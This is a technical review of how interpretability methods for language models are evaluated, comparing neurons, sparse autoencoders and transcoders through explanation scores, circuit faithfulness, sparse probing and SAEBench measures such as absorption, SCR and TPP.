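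The better description would score low on standard explanation metrics. The neuron acts before the model writes "John", so a fuzzing test would mark the token before the name, and a scorer checking for "John" would probably reject it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts had the same problem when they included a latent's effect on the output.

The output descriptions also depend on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap use to read the vectors. The lens translates activations at an intermediate layer into concepts by averaging derivatives over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and they built a version that mostly discards them. The version of the lens can therefore change what a neuron appears to write, although this is unlikely to affect an example as clear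 as "John".

### Would latents gain from the same treatment?

Each of these changes could be made for SAE latents too, and most would probably raise their scores:

| Change in the test | Likely effect on SAE latents |
|---|---|
| Describe each sign separately | None, because latents are never negative |
| Keep the best of 25 descriptions | Higher scores |
| Test only strong activations | Higher scores, since explanations get less accurate at weak activations |
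| Allow several modes | Higher scores for latents with several meanings |
| Describe the output as well | Higher intervention scores, with little or no gain in detection |

Only the first change corrects a disadvantage specific to neurons. The others make the test easier, or fairer, for any unit. Choi and colleagues say their method would work on SAE latents, but they applied it to neurons. Cammarata's 90% and the detection and simulation results of Tigges and colleagues are also for neurons. None of these figures can be compared with an SAE score from 2023 or 2025 to decide which unit is better.

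Simulation scores from different papers can misleadingly suggest that neurons have caught up with SAE latents. Choi and colleagues' neurons averaged 0.38 with a prompted Llama 70B as the simulator. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison of transcoders with SAEs, which also used Llama 70B as the simulator, SAE latents from Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.34. But the neurons were scored using the best of 25 descriptions, on 20 top-activating passages and 5 random ones. The latents were scored using an ordinary description, on 50 activating passages spread across the whole activation range. The two papers also studied different models.

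Explanation scores also favour SAEs in one respect. An SAE doesn't reconstruct its input perfectly, and nobody explains or scores the part it leaves out, whereas neurons leave nothing out. If an SAE failed to capture the activity that is hardest to describe, its average explanation score might go up.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made a more even comparison. They asked how many units are needed to account for a behaviour, which requires no explanations at all. The behaviour was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B: after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The set of units that produces such a behaviour is called a circuit $C$. To test one, they set all the other units to their mean activations and measured $m$, the model's preference for the correct verb form, before any further processing:

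$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ is the full model, $\overline C$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its mean. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit at its mean, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 with the circuit removed, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

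Arora and colleagues used the MLP's real neurons, which are the activations before its final matrix, where each has its own nonlinearity. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but those are no more special than the coordinates of the residual stream. Using the real neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller, which closed much of the gap with SAEs.

The second change replaced integrated gradients with RelP as the method for choosing units. Both methods multiply the change in a unit's activation by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on that activation. Integrated gradients averages the estimate over several steps between two inputs, while RelP computes it once, with the nonlinearities frozen at their current values. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the rest of the gap closed.

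Arora and colleagues applied both methods to both neurons and SAEs, so each could benefit from RelP. The neurons gained more from it, while it helped SAEs on MLP outputs slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. The SAE circuits could even include the reconstruction error as a unit. Results on two Gemma 2 models were in the same direction.

This is good evidence that the older comparisons underrated neurons, but it covers only short template sentences about grammar and particular sets of SAEs. A small circuit is also not necessarily readable, because two hundred neurons can account for a behaviour without any of them having a good one-sentence description.

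### Larger models and stranger text

One reply to Goodfire concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, about 7.8%, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% as a budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, the share fell with size while the number rose:

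| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest Gemma has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read all the descriptions to understand one token. SAEs often have an L0 of 32 to 128 active features per token, but they also leave a reconstruction error, so this count isn't equivalent to the neuron count.

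The choice of model also made neurons look sparser. Goodfire's 7.8% excludes a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though 12% are enough when all the neurons are ranked together.

inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons look unusually selective when measured only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself. But it suggests a rule for comparisons: an expert's neurons and a dictionary's latents should be measured on the same tokens.

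None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function. inneratom-ai counted neurons but didn't label them, and plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the choice of text. It argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so explanations should predict behaviour in new situations. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, glitch tokens (rare tokens that trigger odd behaviour), system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should help a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

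The argument is sound, and OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar text. But the argument also applies to SAEs. Unusual text would change the ranking only if it lowered one method's scores more than the other's, and either method could be the one more affected. Neurons might respond to unusual text in ways that ordinary text rarely triggers, while an SAE has the added problem that its dictionary was fitted to a particular corpus and may reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly.

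### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Two learned dictionaries are easier to compare because the researcher can give them the same width, sparsity and training data. Paulo and colleagues did this for transcoders and SAEs, training both with TopK on 8 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B explained each latent from 40 activating passages, four from each tenth of its activation range, and scored the explanation on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. Detection and fuzzing were run on 500 latents per dictionary. Simulation was run on 50 per dictionary and used only the activating passages.

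The skip transcoder beat the SAE in every setting, by these amounts:

| Model | L0 | Fuzzing (points) | Detection (points) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.09 |

Firing rate is unlikely to explain why transcoders score higher than SAEs. With equal width and equal L0, the average firing rate is the same, and Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in how the rates were distributed. The skip connection isn't the reason either, although it does part of the computation and doesn't have to be explained. On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder scored within about four points of the skip version on both fuzzing and detection, and far above the SAE.

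The lead was much smaller on the larger models. At the same L0, the lead on Gemma was about a third of the lead on Pythia-160M. The dictionaries for the larger models were also wider, and the Llama and Gemma ones came from a different corpus, so model size, dictionary width or corpus could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the large gap on Pythia is a poor guide to what a researcher would gain on a bigger model.

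A subtler difference is that the SAE's latents respond to the MLP's output, while the transcoder's respond to the MLP's input. If text that activates directions in the input is easier to describe than text that activates directions in the output, transcoders would score higher even if their training objective had no advantage. Comparing the transcoder with an SAE of the same width and L0 trained on the MLP's input would separate the two explanations. If the choice of activations explained the higher scores, they would not support the broader claim that the transcoder objective yields more interpretable units. It would still make sense to prefer skip transcoders to SAEs on MLP outputs, since the skip transcoders also did less damage to the models' predictions.

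The lead also depends on the kind of score. On SAEBench's sparse probing tests, skip transcoders and SAEs performed about equally well, though skip transcoders were slightly ahead in later layers. Their feature absorption rates were also similar, but noisy.

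## Sparse probing as a test of a dictionary

Sparse probing is the other main family of scores, which uses labelled concepts instead of explanations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for neurons and used it to look for more than 100 features in seven language models. Researchers now also use it to rank dictionaries. For example, *ReSAE* (2026) reports that on Gemma 2 9B, probes limited to one latent score 0.840 with its new dictionaries and 0.786 with ordinary SAEs.

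### The algorithm

Karvonen and colleagues run the test in SAEBench as follows.

1. Take texts with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a biography describes a doctor. SAEBench uses 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts per concept, each cut to 128 tokens.
2. Average each unit's activation over the tokens of each text. Call the result $z_{j,i}$ for text $j$ and unit $i$.
3. Rank the units by $d_i=|m_i^{+}-m_i^{-}|$, where $m_i^{+}$ is the mean of $z_{j,i}$ over the positive training texts and $m_i^{-}$ is its mean over the negative ones.
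4. Keep the $k$ units with the largest $d_i$ and fit a logistic regression on them, which estimates the probability of a positive label as $1/(1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i z_{j,i})})$.
5. Measure the accuracy of this probe on the test texts, and average over concepts.

The ranking in step 3 depends on a unit's scale as well as on how well it separates the texts. Suppose latent A fires at strength 10 on 60% of the positive texts and 50% of the negative ones, while latent B fires at strength 1 on 95% and 5%. The differences in mean activation are 1.0 and 0.9, so the algorithm picks A when $k=1$, and the probe gets about 55% of a balanced test right instead of the 95% it would get with B. Gurnee and colleagues found that this ranking did about as well as more complex ones, but they tested it on neurons, and it could still put a dictionary at a disadvantage if the dictionary's latents differ a lot in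 scale. Delisle and Tan avoid the problem by ranking latents by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent fires, which ignores strength.

### What one unit can show

With $k=1$, the probe is a threshold on a single number. A high score means the dictionary has one unit whose activity separates the labelled texts. With a larger $k$, the probe can add units, and the sum can separate the texts well even if no single unit has a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases. Their summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, so a probe with $k=3$ would have scored very well using three polysemantic neurons.

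A high score at $k=1$ doesn't show that the unit has only one meaning either, because the probe is trained and tested only on the labelled set. Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that could tell a two-word phrase from its separate words almost perfectly, but the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of other phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which barely affected the F1 because the negative examples came from random text, where section headings are rare.

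The unit may also track something that only correlates with the label, and the dictionary still gets full credit for it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found one latent that separated three different categories of news article with an AUC of about 0.99 each. A single latent can hardly represent three topics, and they concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. In a task that required distinguishing human from AI writing, a latent that mostly fires on punctuation reached 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

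Probing also doesn't test the decoder, because the probe uses only the encoder's activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma SAE, so that every latent kept its activations but wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The probing score at $k=5$ only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, even though the shuffled dictionary would be useless for changing the model's behaviour.

### Should every concept have its own unit?

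A low score at $k=1$ is a fault only if a good decomposition gives each labelled concept its own unit. But the concept "starts with the letter L" is a union of two concepts, capital L and lowercase l, and a dictionary could reasonably have a latent for each.

Suppose the positive examples fall into several kinds with shares $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots$, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each kind. On a balanced test, a probe with $k$ latents then has an accuracy of

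$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\sum_{i\le k}p_i\Big).$$

If half of the words start with a capital, the first dictionary's score is 0.75 at $k=1$ and 1 at $k=2$. A dictionary with a single latent for both cases scores 1 at $k=1$. But if 90% of the words start with a lowercase letter, the first dictionary scores 0.95 at $k=1$, although it hasn't changed. And if the label were "starts with a capital L", with lowercase words among the negatives, the first dictionary would score higher than the second. So which dictionary scores higher depends on which concept the researcher happened to label.

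In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this split in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, where latent 7112 fires on words with a lowercase l and latent 7657 on words with a capital L. The probe's F1 for L jumped when they went from one latent to two, while for N it stayed about level. They don't consider such a split a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and some users would prefer them separate.

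Feature absorption also lowers the score at $k=1$, and unlike a clean split, it is a real fault. In another Gemma SAE, for example, the latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short". The score alone doesn't distinguish absorption from a clean split. To separate them, Chanin and colleagues count a latent as part of a split if adding it to the sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. They then look for words that all the latents in the split miss but an ordinary probe on the full activations classifies correctly. Wider dictionaries tend to split concepts more, so a ranking at $k=1$ can place them lower because of absorption or merely because of clean splits.

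The labelled concept may also not quite match the model's. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that represent athletes and found separate ones for different sports. On ordinary text, most of these turned out to be general sports neurons that also fired on athletes' names, and the hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada. A probe for "is an athlete" would need several of them. One can test for a union like this by checking whether the units fire together. If each fires on its own kind of athlete, they are parts of a union, whereas superposed neurons fire on the same examples. This test doesn't work for a concept like "living female soccer player", which a model might represent by combining three clear units.

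### Two versions of the benchmark

The original SAEBench test has 35 tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. The later version, sae-probes, uses the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. These range from US states to grammatical errors, and 21 are about two-word phrases such as "living room". In their paper, the probe uses the activations at the last token instead of an average over the text. Its L1 penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero, and cross-validation sets the penalty's strength. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* package makes the tasks available for other SAEs.

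Chanin ran both versions five times on each of four public SAEs. The average accuracies were:

| SAE | Original, $k=1$ | sae-probes, $k=1$ | Original, $k=5$ | sae-probes, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.822 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 0.756 | 0.763 | 0.871 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 0.722 | 0.763 | 0.852 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.869 | 0.785 |

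The two versions give some different results. At $k=1$, the Llama SAE scores higher than both Gemma SAEs on the original tasks but lower than both on sae-probes. The smaller Gemma SAE leads the larger one by 0.034 on the original tasks, but they are level on sae-probes. The choice of $k$ matters more on the original tasks, where four extra latents add about 0.09 to 0.13, compared with only about 0.04 on sae-probes.

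Sae-probes gives more consistent results than the original test. Using repeated runs on the larger Gemma SAE, Chanin calculates that two single runs at $k=1$ must differ by at least 0.035 on the original test to be distinguishable from noise, compared with 0.004 on sae-probes. Chanin attributes the improvement to the larger set of tasks and the cross-validated penalty. These thresholds only account for variation from rerunning the test on a fixed SAE. When *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) retrained one SAE design with five different seeds, the sae-probes accuracy at $k=1$ had a standard deviation of 0.004, about four times the standard deviation Chanin found from rerunning the test.

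Many of the 113 tasks also test related concepts, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups them into 60 families. In one comparison it describes, a new kind of SAE scored 0.001 to 0.007 lower in AUC than a standard one with all ten random seeds for the probe. But the new SAE was ahead on 29 of the 60 families, so a slightly different choice of concepts could easily have reversed the result.

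### A weak opponent and a strong one

SAEs look good in SAEBench because they are compared with a very weak baseline. Karvonen and colleagues report that all their SAEs significantly outperform a probe on $k$ coordinates of the residual stream, which scores 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. But Gurnee and colleagues had already pointed out that there is no reason to expect a few of those coordinates to represent a concept. Even a dictionary with random weights reached about 0.74 with five latents in Chanin's tests. Beating 0.65 therefore shows only that an SAE's latents are better than arbitrary coordinates.

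A strong baseline is the dense probe, an ordinary classifier that uses all the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already has dense probes would gain anything from SAEs. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and public SAEs of three widths. They gave the SAE probes 16 or 128 latents and compared them with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

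Their main comparison, which they call a "quiver of arrows", imitates how a practitioner would choose a method. For each task, they pick the method with the best AUC on validation data and record its AUC on the test data. They do this once with only the dense methods and once with the SAE probes added, and the difference in test AUC measures how much the SAE probes help. Choosing the method on validation data avoids a common trap, because with enough SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the dense probe on the test data by luck.

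They expected SAEs to help most when the training data are poor, since a short list of meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activations. It didn't turn out that way:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
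| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels, or from the wrong distribution, are a poor guide to which method to pick. For the smallest training sets, many methods had perfect validation scores. Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of the SAE, but SAE probes still brought no gain. They found similar results on Llama 3.1 8B, though they didn't repeat the distribution shift test on that model.

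Changing the opponent also changed the verdict within their own study. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the dense probes on 2.2% of a sample of tasks. When the SAE probe could take each latent's maximum over the whole text, its win rate rose to 19.6%. But the dense probe was still reading only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave it access to the whole text as well, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

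$$\text{score}(X)=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, and the probe learns the vectors $q$ and $v$. The SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. The three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper refers to 60, so the swing comes from a small number of wins. Still, the middle comparison alone would have given readers a much better impression of SAEs.

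Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels published early results from over 60 datasets under the title "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the newer results as substantially more negative.

Other groups have reported that SAE features classify better than a model's raw activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that these results needn't contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in which latents they use, how they combine tokens, which classifier they train and which baseline they choose. That seems right, so readers can learn very little from a claim like "SAE probes beat dense probes" without those details.

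### Losing to a dense probe

This need not discredit sparse probing as a test of dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues knew that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, but kept the tasks. They describe sparse probing as a diagnostic that tests whether a dictionary trained without labels has isolated a concept in a few latents. It can serve that purpose even if nobody uses those latents as a classifier.

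This is a good reply, and for $k=1$ one can make it more precise. On a single token, a latent of a ReLU SAE has the activation $f_i(x)=\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x+b_i)$, so for any threshold $t\ge 0$,

$$f_i(x)>t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad w_i\cdot x+b_i>t.$$

A probe on one latent is therefore a linear classifier on the full activations, with a direction that the SAE fixed in advance. It can't be more accurate than the best linear classifier, which can use any direction. With plenty of clean data, a dense probe should get close to that best classifier, so the single latent can at best roughly match the dense probe. Lower accuracy in that setting is not evidence about whether the SAE is good. With few examples or bad labels, the latent could be more accurate than the dense probe, so the negative results in those conditions are more informative.

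A latent did beat a dense probe in one case. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and had three language models vote on 1,000 of them. The vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote far more often than the dense probe did. Presumably the dense probe had learned some of the labelling errors, which a latent trained without labels couldn't do. Over all the sentences, though, the two were about equally accurate.

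If sparse probing is a diagnostic, the dense probe is more useful as an upper bound than as a competing method. A score of 0.58 at $k=1$ doesn't count against a dictionary if a dense probe gets only 0.60, because the model may barely represent the concept at that layer. If the dense probe gets 0.95, the information is there and the dictionary hasn't captured it in one latent. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* trains probes on the original activations, on the SAE's reconstruction, on all the latents together, and on one, two and five latents. If accuracy drops at the reconstruction, the SAE lost the information, whereas if it drops only at small $k$, the SAE kept the information but spread it over many latents. SAEBench's single average can't distinguish these two cases.

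*SynthSAEBench* reports poor SAE probing results even on synthetic data, where every feature is a direction by construction. So although a language model may not store its concepts as separate directions, poor probing results can come at least partly from the SAEs themselves.

A high score also doesn't prove that a latent has isolated the concept. In the "living room" task, one latent reached an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. Standard sparse probing would not have caught this, because its test texts come from the same source as its training texts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes a related gap in public benchmarks, none of which holds back known combinations of concepts to see whether a probe still works on them.

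## Dictionary size and architecture

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs that varied in width, L0 and training method. They used eight measures, including explanation scores and sparse probing, and an SAE that led on one measure often didn't lead on the others.

### The measures in SAEBench

SAEBench covers seven kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-anneal. A Gated SAE computes which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate, and a P-anneal SAE gradually changes the form of its sparsity penalty during training. Karvonen and colleagues trained each kind at widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, with six target L0 values between 20 and 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M.

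The suite has five measures besides explanation scores, probing and absorption. One, loss recovered, measures reconstruction. It equals 1 if the model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the real activations, and 0 if the model predicts as badly as it does with the activations set to zero. Another, RAVEL, tests whether swapping latents can change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives, French. A third, the unlearning test, measures whether suppressing latents removes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and leaves its other knowledge intact.

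Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether a few latents contain all of an unwanted concept. The researcher trains a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researcher then sets the latents most relevant to gender to zero and tests the classifier on biographies with both genders in both professions:

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

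$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned profession directly. If the removal raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is 0.43.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several concepts, each with its own probe. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for concept $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the researcher zeroes the latents for concept $i$. In terms of lost accuracy,

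$$\text{TPP}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

If zeroing a profession's latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe by 0.25 on average and that of the other probes by 0.02, the TPP score is 0.23. The main SCR and TPP results come from zeroing 20 latents at a time, few enough for a person to read.

### No architecture leads on everything

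In the usual range of L0, from about 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. On absorption and SCR, they led by 30–40%. But at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven architectures, ahead of only P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these differences disappeared, although P-anneal and ReLU still did worse than the others.

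ReLU SAEs came last on reconstruction, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but those with 65,536 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores in the suite. Ranking SAEs by single-latent probing alone, with no limit on L0, would therefore have put a ReLU SAE first. The lead may not mean much, since probing scores fell in a narrow range and Karvonen and colleagues found that they barely separated architectures.

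The ranking also depends on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, so the case for it on SCR rests mainly on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues plausibly suggest that a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

### What happens as dictionaries get wider

Increasing the width from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, at an L0 between 40 and 200, had opposite effects on different measures:

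| Measure | Most architectures | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Better | Better |
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| SCR | Worse | Generally better |

Karvonen and colleagues found the same conflict in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, at widths from 16,000 to a million latents. Explanation scores and reconstruction improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP scores got worse.

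Part of the rise in explanation scores with dictionary width could come from the test. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on one token in 51 in the narrowest dictionary and one in 819 in the widest. SAEBench's detection test uses mostly random negatives, which tends to raise the scores of latents that fire rarely. Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare latents with equal firing rates, so we can't tell from their results how much of the rise comes from this effect and how much from a real gain in clarity.

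Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500, and SCR still fell with width for most designs. (They name Matryoshka as the only exception in the text but add ReLU in a figure caption.) The fall is therefore hard to explain by 20 latents being a smaller share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one. Undertraining is harder to rule out, because they trained all widths on the same number of tokens and caution that large dictionaries may benefit from more.

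Among SAEs of equal width, those with better reconstruction tended to have lower explanation scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a rank correlation of −0.66 between the two measures across 246 SAEBench dictionaries, and −0.88 among those with 4,096 latents. Yet both measures improve with width. A researcher who compared a wide SAE trained with a new method to a narrower baseline could therefore credit the method for improvements in both measures that came from the extra latents.

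### Splitting and absorption

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes much of the decline in SCR. Anthropic's early work on SAEs gives an example of splitting with base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Each of the three is easy to describe, but someone who wants to remove base64 from the model has to find them all, and 20 latents may not be enough to remove a broader concept.

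Splitting is weak evidence of how the model organises its concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies because it models every activation as a sparse sum of parts. The model might still represent base64 as one concept with three subtypes.

Absorption leaves a gap in a general latent. If a dictionary has latents for "mammal" and "pig", both should fire on text about pigs, but training rewards the SAE for using only one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove this for the two most common ways of enforcing sparsity. Suppose an activation contains the "mammal" direction with strength 3, and everything else about pigs in a perpendicular direction with strength 4. Two separate latents add $3+4=7$ to a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty. A single "pig" latent that points along the combined direction needs a strength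 of only

$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5,$$

and it reconstructs the activation equally well. It also uses one of a TopK SAE's $k$ places instead of two. Training therefore favours a "mammal" latent that fires on mammals except pigs.

SAEBench measures absorption on spelling. For each token, it calculates how much of the direction for the first letter comes from the main latents for that letter, $P_{\text{main}}$, and how much from other latents, $P_{\text{abs}}$. If the main latents fall short and others make up for it, the token's absorption score is

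$$\frac{P_{\text{abs}}}{P_{\text{abs}}+P_{\text{main}}},$$

so a token with $P_{\text{abs}}=3$ and $P_{\text{main}}=1$ scores 0.75. All other tokens score 0. The measure allows for partial absorption, where the general latent still fires but only weakly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a broad sweep of dictionaries, rising with both width and sparsity.

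Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, hedging, in which a latent mixes several correlated features because there are too few latents for each feature to have its own. Making a dictionary narrower can therefore reduce one problem while causing another. The sparsity penalty also matters. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs of increasing width on a toy network whose task limits the number of meaningful features. With a strong enough penalty, the number of features the SAEs found levelled off as width increased. With a weak penalty, it kept growing because the extra latents split features the SAE had already found. No such limit is known for language models, so a rising number of latents there could reflect either new concepts or more splitting.

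### What the average over latents leaves out

SAEBench computes a dictionary's explanation score from a sample of 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes. An average of this kind rewards splitting whenever the narrow latents are easier to describe than the broad one they replace. Suppose a dictionary has ten latents, including one for mathematics, and all score 0.75. A wider dictionary keeps the other nine and replaces the mathematics latent with five for algebra, geometry and so on, which score 0.95 each. The average rises to

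$$\frac{9\times0.75+5\times0.95}{14}\approx0.82,$$

although the dictionary covers no new subject. A user who wanted to know whether the model is doing mathematics would arguably be worse off. Copying every latent would leave the average unchanged, and deleting the latents with the lowest scores would raise it.

Other tests can penalise splitting instead. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests whether each latent's direction has a specific role in the model's attention. If several latents share a direction that one latent used to cover, each has a weaker signal and may fail. The percentage of latents that pass can also fall because the dictionary is larger, even if the same number pass. Percentages therefore can't be compared across dictionary widths without also knowing how many latents passed.

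Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that extra latents aren't always wasteful. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768. Adding these to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Averaging interpretability scores over the smaller SAE's latents cannot reveal this gap.

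Many latents in larger SAEs recombined what the smaller ones already had. Leask and colleagues give a hypothetical example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires. "Blue square" is a clear description and should score well, even though the nine latents hide that colour and shape vary independently.

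To look for such combinations in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included science, Germany and famous people. With 2,304 latents, it explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions. That is a lot for such a small dictionary, but it leaves nearly half the variance unexplained, so the first SAE's latents aren't just combinations of simpler ones.

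### Redundancy among the most active latents

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes judging the dictionary as a whole. If people are to use latents as basic units of explanation, which the paper calls atomic interpretable units, the dictionary should meet five criteria:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
- The latents together cover all the concepts that matter.
- Each latent represents one concept.
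- No latent is unused.
- Few latents are active on any one input.

Explanation scores mainly measure the third criterion, and even there a description that lists several meanings can score well. Dictionary width affects several criteria. If the layer contains 10,000 concepts at the level of detail the researcher cares about, a dictionary with 4,096 latents has to omit or merge some of them, while one with 65,536 has to split concepts, duplicate them or leave latents unused. Nobody knows how many concepts a layer of a real model contains, and the number changes with the level of detail.

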